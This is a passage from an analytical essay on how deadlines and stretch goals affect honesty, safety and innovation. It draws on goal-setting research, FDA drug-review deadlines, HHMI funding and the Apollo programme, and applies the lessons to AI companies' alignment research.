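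Locke and Latham, the founders of goal-setting theory, replied the same year in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). They dismissed the evidence as "largely anecdotes". They accepted the experiment on lying but asked, "is this a typical finding?" They also said they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

The objection to anecdotes is fair, because critics who pick scandals after the fact make the same mistake as advocates who pick successes. It is impossible to tell from the Sears case how many companies set equally hard quotas without fraud, or whether the repair staff would have overcharged customers without a quota. Jensen suspected that stretch goals usually do more harm than good, but acknowledged that there was no good statistical evidence on the question.

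The critics, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. They compared the scandals to early reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, an arthritis drug. Those reports did not prove that the drug was dangerous, but they were a good reason to investigate, and its maker eventually withdrew it. The critics conceded that the finding on lying was not typical, but said this was because few experiments on goals had allowed participants to cheat. This is a strong reply, because an experiment in which nobody can lie can't show how common lying is. Latham and Locke (2009) responded again in *Science and Ethics*, whose subtitle is a question about what should count as evidence against goal setting.

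### What later studies found

Further experiments have mostly supported the critics' claims about lying. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez found that high goals led more people to cheat, and that the effect grew with the number of consecutive goals. Starting with a stretch goal increased cheating even if later goals were easier. This is a reason for caution about a research programme that sets one demanding deadline after another.

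The type of goal also seems to matter. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) found in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, which reports laboratory and field studies, that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while outcome goals had worse effects when they were harder. People with a learning goal may have less to hide, since they can still learn from an experiment that fails. Three studies in *Motivated to disengage* (2020) linked high goals to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual moral standards do not apply.

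Much of this work comes from a small circle of researchers. Ordóñez, who took part in the original dispute, worked with Welsh on the consecutive-goals experiment and on a later review of the evidence, *Immoral goals*. The Canadian experiment is valuable partly because it came from outside this circle, but it compared pay schemes and had no group without performance pay.

Meta-analyses provide only indirect evidence. *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao et al., 2024) combined 80 studies with 40,867 participants in 27 countries. Students who cared more about performance cheated slightly more (a correlation of 0.09), and those who cared more about learning cheated somewhat less (−0.16). Both relationships are weak, accounting for less than 1 percent and less than 3 percent of the variation in cheating, and they concern students' own motives rather than goals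 set by someone else. *Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, notes that most research in this area is correlational and relies on self-reported cheating.

The published experiments may also exaggerate the problem. *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments on dishonesty in general, found more lying in laboratories than in the field. It also found substantial evidence of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

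The evidence therefore supports the critics' narrower claim that goals can lead people to misreport, especially when a reward depends on reaching a threshold, the shortfall is small and nobody checks. Locke and Latham still have a good case against the broader claim that goals often do more harm than good, because these studies do not measure how common such lying is at work or compare its harm with the benefit of the extra effort that goals produce.

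### How researchers can game a goal

If a student makes eight words and claims nine, anyone with a dictionary can expose the lie. Research results are rarely this easy to check, and a team can make a failure look like a success without stating anything false. In the threshold model, this weakens the deterrent to overstating a result, so a team could disguise even a large shortfall.

One way to misreport a missed goal is to redefine it after seeing the results. In the 1990s, the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, and the drug did no better than a placebo on either main outcome in the trial's protocol. The 2001 paper nonetheless called the drug effective, based on measures the protocol had not specified. Changing a measure isn't always dishonest, since researchers often learn during a project that their original measure was poor. An honest team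 will say what it changed and why, preferably before it knows which measure gives the better result.

A team can also keep the goal but choose an easier test. Schweitzer and his coauthors cite research on schools that raised their reported pass rates by leaving certain groups of students out of the average. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An alignment team could do as the schools did and test a method only on the kinds of deception the method already detects well. The reported success rate would be accurate but would provide little information about the cases that matter most.

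People also measure activity in place of results because it is easier to count. *Goals Gone Wild* uses the example of a university department that awards tenure mainly for the number of articles published, which gives professors a reason to neglect teaching and the influence of their research. A company could likewise count the alignment papers it has published or the tests it has run without showing that its models have become safer. The same article describes an experiment on choosing stocks in which participants with difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality.

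Teams under pressure may also cut work that the goal does not mention. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build the Pinto, a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000, in time for 1970. *Goals Gone Wild* reports that managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and that the car's fuel tank could ignite in a collision. Financial goals can also lead companies to cut research. Jensen describes a company that met its annual profit target five years in a row, often by cutting spending on research and investment.

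People can neglect work that a goal leaves out without intending to deceive anyone. Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph for a business-school brochure with errors in grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students given a specific goal of correcting one kind. Managers who look only for dishonesty would miss this problem, because the students with specific goals did what the researchers asked.

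## Deadlines in drug review and biomedical research

Those experiments set goals that were hard to reach, so they show little about what a deadline does by itself. Drug review at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, is a better test because officials can always meet a deadline by making a decision.

### The FDA's review clock

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under a law passed that year, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It had six months to review priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. A 1997 law shortened the twelve months to ten. The FDA had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing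 tens of millions of dollars in fees.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. The decline after the sixth month was uneven, with approval still fairly likely in the seventh and ninth months. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

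The 1997 change is the best evidence that the date itself mattered. When standard drugs had a twelve-month deadline, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month. After the deadline moved to ten months, the peak moved to the tenth, although the rate stayed fairly high for a few months afterwards. It is unlikely that drugs became easier to judge by just enough to explain this shift.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that once the agency misses a drug's review deadline, that drug can no longer count towards its annual target, so officials have much less reason to hurry. Similarly, a research team that has missed its target date by a month may have little more to lose by missing it by a year.

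### The dispute over drug safety

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent notice of serious risks on its label.

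The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA deputy director Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that they covered approvals from 1993 to 2005 and showed severe problems in 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings. He said the FDA had also missed many, and released his raw data.

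The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so a few errors could change them substantially. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent. Only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's data counted as near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides may have defined the period differently or disagreed about the dates.

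In their 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues used more detailed statistics on 337 drugs, accounting for the disease each drug treated, how many drugs for it already existed and how much experience the company had. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning, 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, and more safety alerts.

One possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers therefore also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. They report that this comparison supported their findings.

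In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. In their cleaned data, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, was defending his own agency, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. The rush to approve drugs before deadlines is well established, while the harm to safety is plausible but still disputed.

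If the harm is real, it may come from the last stage of review, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines cut this work short, so a drug that deserves approval could still reach doctors with too little warning about its risks. A deadline could similarly lead an AI company to adopt a safety method that works before anyone has had time to study its limits.

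Carpenter and colleagues also explain that an agency might accept this risk because a missed deadline is immediately visible and brings a definite penalty, while a bad decision may not be discovered for years, if ever. They acknowledge that the deadlines could still do more good than harm, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

### Deadlines without penalties

Carpenter defines a deadline as a date that brings a penalty if missed. Public dates for alignment research usually carry no formal penalty, but the FDA's experience is still relevant to them because officials also hurry to meet dates that no rule imposes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found this pattern in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Approvals rise in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent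 of approvals came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

Cohen and colleagues found these surges even though the regulators had no explicit quotas or financial incentives to finish by those dates. They call the behaviour "desk-clearing" and think officials want to complete a certain amount of work before a natural break in the calendar. Drugs approved during the surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs whose reviews were most rushed.

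The objection that difficult drugs run up against deadlines applies less to these results, because a drug's difficulty has no obvious connection with December. The results could still have another explanation, since officials choose which files to finish before a holiday, and those drugs may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for another review before the final decision. An AI company could adapt the holding tank by having other researchers recheck any result that a team announces close to its target date.

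### Why an early review favours the known method

FDA reviewers mainly decide when to stop examining a drug. Researchers also choose which methods to try, and a deadline can change that choice. The economist Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) presents a simple model of this problem, in which someone works for two periods and can use either a known method or a new one in each.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. Using it twice yields 1.0 successes on average. The new method has a 40 percent chance of being one that always works and a 60 percent chance of being one that never does. Someone who tries it first can keep it if it works and return to the known method if it fails. The expected number of successes is then:

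0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1

The new method is the better one to start with, even though it is less likely to succeed at the first attempt, because that attempt shows which method to use next. A review after one period would miss this benefit. It would compare only the expected successes in that period, which are 0.4 for the new method and 0.5 for the known one, so a researcher who feared losing funding at the review would have a reason to choose the known method.

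The same reasoning shows how the time left before a deadline affects the choice. With *n* periods left and a probability *q* that the new method works, trying it first yields *qn* + (1 − *q*)(*n* − 1)/2 successes on average, while the known method yields *n*/2. The new method is therefore worth trying if *q* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). This threshold is about 9 percent with ten periods left, 33 percent with two, and 50 percent in the last period. People who stop trying new ideas as a deadline approaches may therefore be behaving sensibly if results after the deadline are worthless. If later results still have value, they give up on new ideas too soon.

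Sharing results can partly make up for a lack of time. Manso notes that a team should be willing to sacrifice more at the start, because everyone benefits if one member discovers a better method. If one person in a team of ten tries the new method first, the team gives up 0.1 expected successes in the first period. In the second period, there is a 40 percent chance that all ten can switch to a method that always works, raising each person's chance of success from 50 to 100 percent. This adds 0.4 × 10 × 0.5, or 2, expected successes.

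This arithmetic assumes that one failure proves a method useless. But a good method may fail because someone made a mistake or tested it on the wrong model. Researchers may then need several attempts to learn whether it works, and a new idea takes longer to produce useful results.

Manso concludes that the best way to encourage new methods is to tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and to pay well for later success. Someone who starts badly and finishes well should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The employer has to promise this in advance, because it will be tempted to dismiss people after a poor start. Manso's model also favours prompt feedback, so that people know when to abandon a bad idea. He finds that the threat of dismissal discourages both idleness and experiments.

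Manso and Florian Ederer tested the theory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation* by having participants run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Participants could fine-tune the previous manager's choices or look for something better, for example by moving to a new location (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Incentives for Innovation*, 2008). Those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success innovated more and performed better than those on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay.

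A distant deadline can suit this approach if the company judges only the final result. Milestones are harder to use, because those that measure output favour the known method. A company could instead ask at each milestone what the team has learned about whether the new method works.

### Long grants and short grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reviewers liked two of his three projects but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong data in time. He got the data, the NIH renewed his grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

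In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story but suspect it may be atypical, because most scientists under such pressure might have taken the advice. To find out, they studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that encourages its researchers to take risks.

HHMI usually appoints scientists for five years and renews most appointments at least once. The scientists regard the first review as lenient, and anyone who loses the appointment receives two more years of funding while looking for other support. Because HHMI funds people rather than projects, its scientists can drop an idea that isn't working. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and funds a specified project, and the NIH is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

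The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who still needed outside grants, especially from the NIH. A direct comparison would have been unfair because HHMI looks for people who are already outstanding. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's probability of being appointed by HHMI, using characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, previous NIH funding and the number of important papers from the scientist's own laboratory.

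They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI group. In one version, a prize winner with an estimated probability *p* of appointment had a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone with a 60 percent chance counted as 1.5 people and someone with a 20 percent chance counted as a quarter of a person. The researchers also compared scientists' work before and after appointment.

HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than similar prize winners, and 96 percent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more failures, meaning papers with a lower citation ranking than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks.

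The rise in failures is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it looks, because total output rose by 39 percent and failures made up about the same share of papers as before. The share of top papers rose by roughly 40 percent. The papers' topics are better evidence of risk-taking. HHMI scientists worked on newer subjects and were more likely to change subjects after their appointment, and a wider range of journals cited them.

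The study also can't show how much of the difference came from having more time, because HHMI scientists had generous budgets, more prestige, more freedom and better feedback as well. The weighting works only if the researchers measured everything that affected both HHMI's choices and later success, an assumption they admit is strong. HHMI's judges may have recognized promise that doesn't show up in a list of papers and grants.

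HHMI could wait ten years for a slow project. An AI company that expects dangerous systems within four years cannot give its alignment researchers that long, but it can still avoid punishing them for failures in the first year.

### Time pressure and the sense of a mission

Deadlines can also affect how people think from day to day. Amabile, Hadley and Kramer (2002) argued in *Creativity Under the Gun* that important new ideas usually need time to develop. Melymuka reports in *Beating the clock* that their evidence came from the daily diaries of 177 employees on 22 project teams.

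Employees often thought they were most creative under severe deadline pressure, but Amabile says in ArtsJournal's *Myths of the creative workforce* that the 12,000 days in the study showed the opposite. According to Creative Huddle's *Teresa Amabile*, most people were 45 percent less likely to think creatively on high-pressure days than on low-pressure ones. Amabile attributes this to people being unable to engage deeply with a problem under pressure. A manager judging whether a deadline is helping should therefore be wary of relying on the team's impression.

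People who felt they were "on a mission" were an exception, and their creativity was more likely to flourish under time pressure. In Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research*, Amabile describes such teams as fully understanding why they had to hurry, perhaps because a competitor was about to launch the same product or a customer was in desperate need. *Creativity and Time Pressure* (Rivero, 2014) quotes a passage from the original article that also advises managers to protect blocks of the working week from distractions. Amabile and her coauthors still thought it best to avoid the pressure altogether.

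Alignment researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years have a reason to hurry that they can believe in, unlike staff whose manager has picked the end of a quarter as a deadline. But the company would still have to protect their time from meetings and urgent requests to help with a product launch.

The diary study also has limits. A difficult problem can both put people under pressure and leave them short of ideas, even if the pressure itself does no harm. The evidence for the mission exception is what Amabile calls "some instances". Zhang notes in a later paper that research on time pressure and creativity has produced conflicting results. The diaries recorded how much pressure people felt on a particular day, whereas a target four years away may put little pressure on anyone until the last few months.

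## Apollo's end-of-decade deadline

Few projects have combined a public deadline with a sense of mission as closely as Apollo, the American programme that landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. NASA met President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline with five months to spare, but it missed its own earlier target by more than a year and lost three astronauts in a fire on the ground.

### Choosing the date

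In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and a few days later a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. According to NASA, President Kennedy wanted to announce a space programme in which the United States had a strong chance of beating the Soviet Union, and he chose a Moon landing after consulting his advisers. On May 25 he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out".

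NASA was less than three years old, and the country's only human spaceflight had lasted 15 minutes. But NASA had already planned enough to tell Kennedy that a landing by 1967 was technologically feasible, provided he approved it and Congress funded it. Logsdon, in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, therefore rejects the story that officials more or less invented the idea over a weekend that May. In Sitkin's terms, the goal was extremely difficult but less novel than it looked, because engineers could describe how to reach it.

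NASA's initial target for a Moon landing, based on its first estimates, was 1967. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, NASA administrator James Webb knew from the agency's experience how hard it was to meet target dates, so he suggested promising a landing by the end of the decade, which gave NASA two more years. The historian Roger Launius told CNN (2021) that officials were "consciously a little bit vague" about the deadline, since people could argue that the decade ended in either 1969 or 1970.

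NASA kept the earlier date for internal use. At a White House meeting that Kennedy taped in November 1962, Webb told him that NASA was aiming for late 1967 or early 1968 to leave "some leeway within the decade" (*Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, prepared by Dwayne Day). Webb's deputy, Hugh Dryden, explained that NASA made its schedule as tight as it could to keep up the pressure, but did not want to commit publicly to 1967 because unforeseen problems always came up. Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space, had taken 39 months instead of the planned 18 to 24. Robert Seamans, the agency's third-ranking official, said staff had to believe they had a fighting chance of meeting the internal dates, though nobody could guarantee them.

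NASA's *Background and Analysis*, a history of that meeting, describes the schedule NASA was working to at the time.

| | Schedule of October 1962 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Apollo flight with a crew | March 1965 | October 1968 |
| Uncrewed flights of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket | 6 | 2 |
| First landing | Second half of 1967 at the earliest | July 1969 |

The delays used up nearly all of the two years that Webb had asked for. No single date can both push a team and give outsiders a reliable promise. Keeping two dates is one way around this, but it works only if the public date is the later one. An AI company that publishes its tightest internal target will probably miss it, even if the work goes about as well as Apollo did.

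### What Apollo cost

According to the JFK Library (2020), Kennedy used his speech to ask Congress for an extra $7 billion to $9 billion for space over the next five years. Webb gave Congress a figure of between $20 billion and $40 billion for the whole lunar programme. By the November 1962 meeting, he was confident that it would cost less than $20 billion. But Dryden warned Kennedy that practically every programme NASA had run had ended up costing two to three times its first estimate, while Seamans said he would be surprised by an increase of more than 60 percent.

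In 1966 NASA estimated the total cost at $22.7 billion, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). The final cost was about $25 billion, so Webb's wide early range was a better guide than his later, more confident figure. A research organization that publishes only a single estimate of the resources it will need loses this protection against its own optimism.

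NASA's annual budget grew quickly, from about $1 billion in fiscal 1961 to more than $5 billion by the middle of the decade, and at its peak the agency received a little over 4 percent of federal spending. Webb wrote to Kennedy in late 1962 that the lunar programme took three-quarters of NASA's budget. Apollo also held the government's highest priority rating, which gave it first claim on scarce materials. Congress had in effect given NASA the slack that Sitkin's framework calls for, though the agency had little recent success to build on. By fiscal 1968, however, Congress was giving NASA $511 million less than the president had requested.

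### The dispute over priorities

Even with that much money, Kennedy and Webb disagreed about how much priority the landing should have over NASA's other work. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programmes, wanted more than $400 million extra to protect the lunar schedule. Webb turned him down and also refused to let him take the money from space science. Holmes complained to the press and Congress. After *Time* magazine reported the quarrel, Kennedy called Webb, Holmes and others to the Cabinet Room on November 21, 1962.

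On paper, the extra money would bring the first landing forward from October to May 1967. Webb doubted that it would save much time in practice. Seamans agreed that NASA could schedule an earlier landing, but said that a crash programme that ran into trouble could end up taking longer than a steadier one. Holmes replied that lack of money was already holding up work NASA should be doing.

Kennedy then asked Webb whether he thought the lunar landing was NASA's top priority. "No, sir, I do not," Webb answered; he considered it one of several. Kennedy said the other programmes could wait six or nine months without strategic harm, but reaching the Moon second would be serious. He said that everything NASA did ought to be tied to getting there before the Russians, and that otherwise the government should not be spending so much money, because "I'm not that interested in space".

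Webb had practical reasons for resisting. Nobody yet knew whether people could live in weightlessness long enough to reach the Moon, and he did not want NASA to fail at something it had publicly ranked above everything else. He also feared losing the support of scientists who cared more about understanding space than about the landing. And if the president declared that nothing mattered more than the landing, Webb would find it harder to refuse contractors' requests to spend more. The aircraft maker McDonnell, for example, had engineers with too little to do and wanted to spend $25 million a month on its spacecraft, while Webb would allow only $16 million.

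Much of the argument was about which work counted as part of the goal. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, pointed out that nobody knew what the Moon's surface was like, so the engineers designing the lander needed robotic probes to examine it first. Kennedy accepted that anything essential to the landing should share its priority, but it was hard to tell in advance what was essential. Centaur, an upper-stage rocket for robotic missions, was not part of Apollo, but it gave NASA its first experience with liquid hydrogen, the fuel for the upper stages of the Saturn V. An alignment team under a deadline also has to guess whether research that looks peripheral is essential to its goal.

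Kennedy asked Webb to set out his views in a letter and eventually accepted his main points. He did not add the money or order a faster schedule. NASA's history suggests that the money would have made little difference. The lunar module, which carried the astronauts down to the surface, was not ready to land until the summer of 1969, because its designers had technical problems that more staff could not solve.

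Kennedy's own commitment was weaker than his speeches implied. Ten days after announcing the goal, he proposed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that their countries fly a joint mission, and he raised the idea again at the United Nations in September 1963. That same month, according to the JFK Library (2011), he told Webb that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt". The public saw the budget grow but did not hear these doubts until decades later.

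### From daily tasks to the Moon

Apollo employed 400,000 Americans at one time, according to NASA, many of them on small parts of the project. In *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, Carton (2018) examined how NASA's leaders helped these employees connect their work with the moon landing. He searched speeches, memos, recordings and 95 published interviews for what leaders said about NASA's goals and how employees described their jobs.

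Carton found that a concrete, dated goal made the Moon feel closer than a general ambition to explore space did, but also made the task look implausible. Neil Armstrong recalled that going from a 20-minute flight to a lunar landing seemed almost beyond belief. Breaking the goal into thousands of steps made each one manageable, but people who concentrated on those steps lost sight of the landing itself.

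According to Carton, a short list of milestones helped. Mercury would put a person into orbit, Gemini would show that two spacecraft could dock, and Apollo would do everything else. Employees called the programmes "stepping stones", and could explain how a job on Gemini brought a landing nearer. By late 1967 only Apollo remained, so Owen Maynard, the chief of mission operations, wrote six new milestones on blackboards around NASA's Houston centre. They ran from uncrewed tests of the Saturn V to crewed tests in orbit around the Moon.

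The students in the airline experiment also had milestones, in the form of yearly profit targets, but they missed most of them and their commitment fell. Missing a target showed them only that they were behind. Each of NASA's milestones, by contrast, demonstrated an ability needed for the next one. A team could miss its planned date for docking two spacecraft and still learn how to dock them.

Like most success stories, the study has a weakness in its evidence. Carton relies partly on what people said after they knew that the landing had succeeded, and he acknowledges that former staff with bad memories of the programme may be hard to find. The janitor's remark in his title is apocryphal, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, although Carton found real employees who expressed a similar feeling.

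Carton's account of Kennedy is also hard to reconcile with the 1962 tape. He credits Kennedy with narrowing NASA's aims to the advancement of science and dropping "preeminence in space" as a separate aim. But in the Cabinet Room, Kennedy said the purpose was to beat the Soviet Union, while Webb argued for science. Employees heard the speeches rather than the tape, so Carton may still be right about what motivated them. His evidence on milestones is more convincing than his claim that Kennedy planned the whole structure.

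### All-up testing

Holmes resigned in June 1963, and his successor, George Mueller, ordered a review of the schedule. He concluded that at its current pace NASA might not land anyone on the Moon until 1971. Holmes had wanted more money to speed up the program, but Mueller decided to cut the number of test flights.

Rocket engineers had usually tested a large rocket one stage at a time, first flying the bottom stage with dummy stages on top, then replacing each dummy with a working stage once the stage below had flown successfully. Under Mueller's "all-up" approach, every stage was live from the first flight. He cut the planned uncrewed flights of the Saturn V from six to three and dropped the crewed flights of the smaller Saturn I.

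Suppose a rocket has three stages, each with a 10 percent chance of failing the first time it flies, and engineers can fix any fault once they have seen it. Testing one stage at a time takes at least three flights, and 3.3 on average. All-up testing, in which all the stages fly together from the start, as NASA chose to do, takes 1.3 on average, because one flight is enough if nothing fails and each failure adds another. All-up testing therefore saves two flights, however unreliable the stages are.

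All-up testing provides less evidence that the rocket is safe than stage-by-stage testing does. In stage-by-stage testing, the first stage flies successfully three times before a crew boards, while in all-up testing it may fly only once. A hidden fault that causes trouble on one flight in ten has a 27 percent chance of appearing in three flights but only a 10 percent chance in one. All-up testing can also make a failure harder to diagnose, since more new parts are working at the same time.

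The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second flight, the following April, two engines shut down early. Engineers worked out the causes on the ground, and NASA used the third rocket to send three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. NASA would very probably have missed the deadline without all-up testing, but the success of the gamble doesn't show how good the odds were. An engine shutdown also appears immediately in the flight data, whereas an AI company that skipped safety tests to meet a date might not find out what it had missed.

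### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft on the launch pad. The rocket carried no fuel, but the cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, which makes materials burn fiercely. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc, and filled the cabin with toxic gas. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove even under good conditions, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died of asphyxiation before rescuers could reach them.

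Webb appointed the Apollo 204 Review Board. Time's *Space Blind Spot* noted that six of the board's eight members worked for NASA, but its findings were still severe. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* quotes the board's finding that the organizations responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous", so nobody had prepared the usual emergency procedures. The board also criticized the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control. Engineers had not protected the wiring properly, nobody had run a vibration test on a complete spacecraft, and investigators found a wrench socket left inside. The board cautioned that it had set out to describe defects, and that readers should not take its report as an indictment of the whole space programme.

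Official findings give only limited support for blaming the Apollo 1 fire on the deadline. The Senate committee that reviewed the accident mainly blamed complacency, which had set in after NASA used pure oxygen safely throughout Mercury and Gemini. Some of the dangerous choices were also made partly for safety. Engineers had considered a quick-opening hatch but decided that the risk of it opening accidentally in space outweighed its benefits. Staff had changed the test procedures at the last minute without writing the changes down, but the review board found that this did not contribute to the fire.

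The most direct evidence about the schedule comes from Webb, who told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft drew partly on knowledge that existed at the time of the fire but that NASA could not have used "without major change in the whole schedule". His example of an improvement was removing combustible material from the cabin, though he did not make clear whether NASA had known enough to do that earlier. He was at least admitting that the schedule had kept some known improvements out of the spacecraft.

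The Apollo 1 fire delayed the first crewed flight by more than a year and a half, and NASA raised its estimate of Apollo's total cost by $472 million, largely because of the longer schedule. The agency restricted flammable materials, designed a new hatch and set up a flight safety office that did not report to the managers in charge of the flights. If Kennedy had promised a landing in 1967, NASA would already have been certain to miss that date when the fire broke out, and would have faced more pressure to fly again quickly.

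The committee still defended the deadline. It argued that without scheduled goals, a programme this large would take ever more time and money, but that safety had to come first even if NASA missed its dates. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that "the goal is more incentive than directive" and that a landing in the early 1970s would be no disaster. This is a sensible way to treat a dated target, but senators would have helped NASA's staff more by telling them so before the accident.

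### The Phillips review

More than a year before the fire, NASA had written evidence that its main contractor, North American Aviation, was in trouble. The company was building the Apollo spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V, and both were late and over budget. Mueller asked Major General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's programme director, to find out why. Phillips took a team to the company in late 1965 and sent its president the results on December 19.

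Phillips (1965) told the company in the *Phillips Report* that he could find no solid basis for confidence in its future performance. The company had rescheduled one major test of the rocket stage five times, delaying it by more than a year in total. Its cost estimate for ten of these stages had more than tripled. It was shipping hardware with thousands of hours of work unfinished, and NASA's inspectors were finding many defects that its own inspectors had missed. The team thought the company could do the job better with fewer people.

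The team also found that managers had no effective way to compare results with plans. It wrote that "plans are changed to reflect performance," a practice that hides delays.

NASA did not tell Congress about any of this. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review in February 1967 after a tip from a reporter. One NASA official replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." In May, after the document's existence became public, NASA officials described the review to the committee as "an extraordinary effort". Mondale complained that they had argued over whether it was a report or just notes, although it was labeled a report at least ten times in its own text. The committee first obtained it from an unofficial source. Webb had apparently not known that it existed.

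NASA witnesses testified that the problems Phillips described had not caused the fire. Brooke and Percy did not claim otherwise, but they pointed out that nobody had identified the exact source of ignition and that the spacecraft had been on the production line while Phillips's team was inspecting the factory. They were more troubled that Congress might never have heard of the problems if nobody had died.

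The hearings established a failure of reporting more clearly than any link with the accident. The committee called the review proper management and praised its thoroughness, but said NASA should have told Congress about the situation. Brooke and Percy suggested making reports less dependent on NASA's judgment by setting fixed triggers, such as a projected overrun of 15 percent on a major contract, more than five missed major deadlines in a year, or any problem serious enough to need a special review like the one Phillips led. An AI company could adopt similar triggers for its dated goals, so that staff would not have to decide during a crisis whether bad news was important enough to publish.

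### How far the comparison holds

Apollo is a good precedent for some of what AI companies are attempting, but it had advantages that alignment research lacks. Its engineers worked with largely known physics. They still met surprises, and Seamans said NASA's people had underestimated the difficulty of hydrogen engines by a factor of three, but they could usually get the missing knowledge in time. When they didn't know whether the Moon's surface would support a lander, NASA sent a probe to find out. Alignment researchers have no equivalent way to examine AI systems that haven't been built yet.

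Apollo also had an endpoint that anyone could recognize. Gene Kranz, one of NASA's flight directors, called the landing "the ultimate pass/fail". No official could have called a flight past the Moon a success. Yet NASA still hid serious trouble along the way, which suggests that a clear endpoint does little to keep interim reports honest. A company with a vague endpoint gives outsiders no way to check either its interim reports or its final result.

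Congress voted on NASA's budget every year, so citizens could compare what Kennedy had promised with what NASA received. A company that promises computing power to a research team rarely publishes comparable figures.

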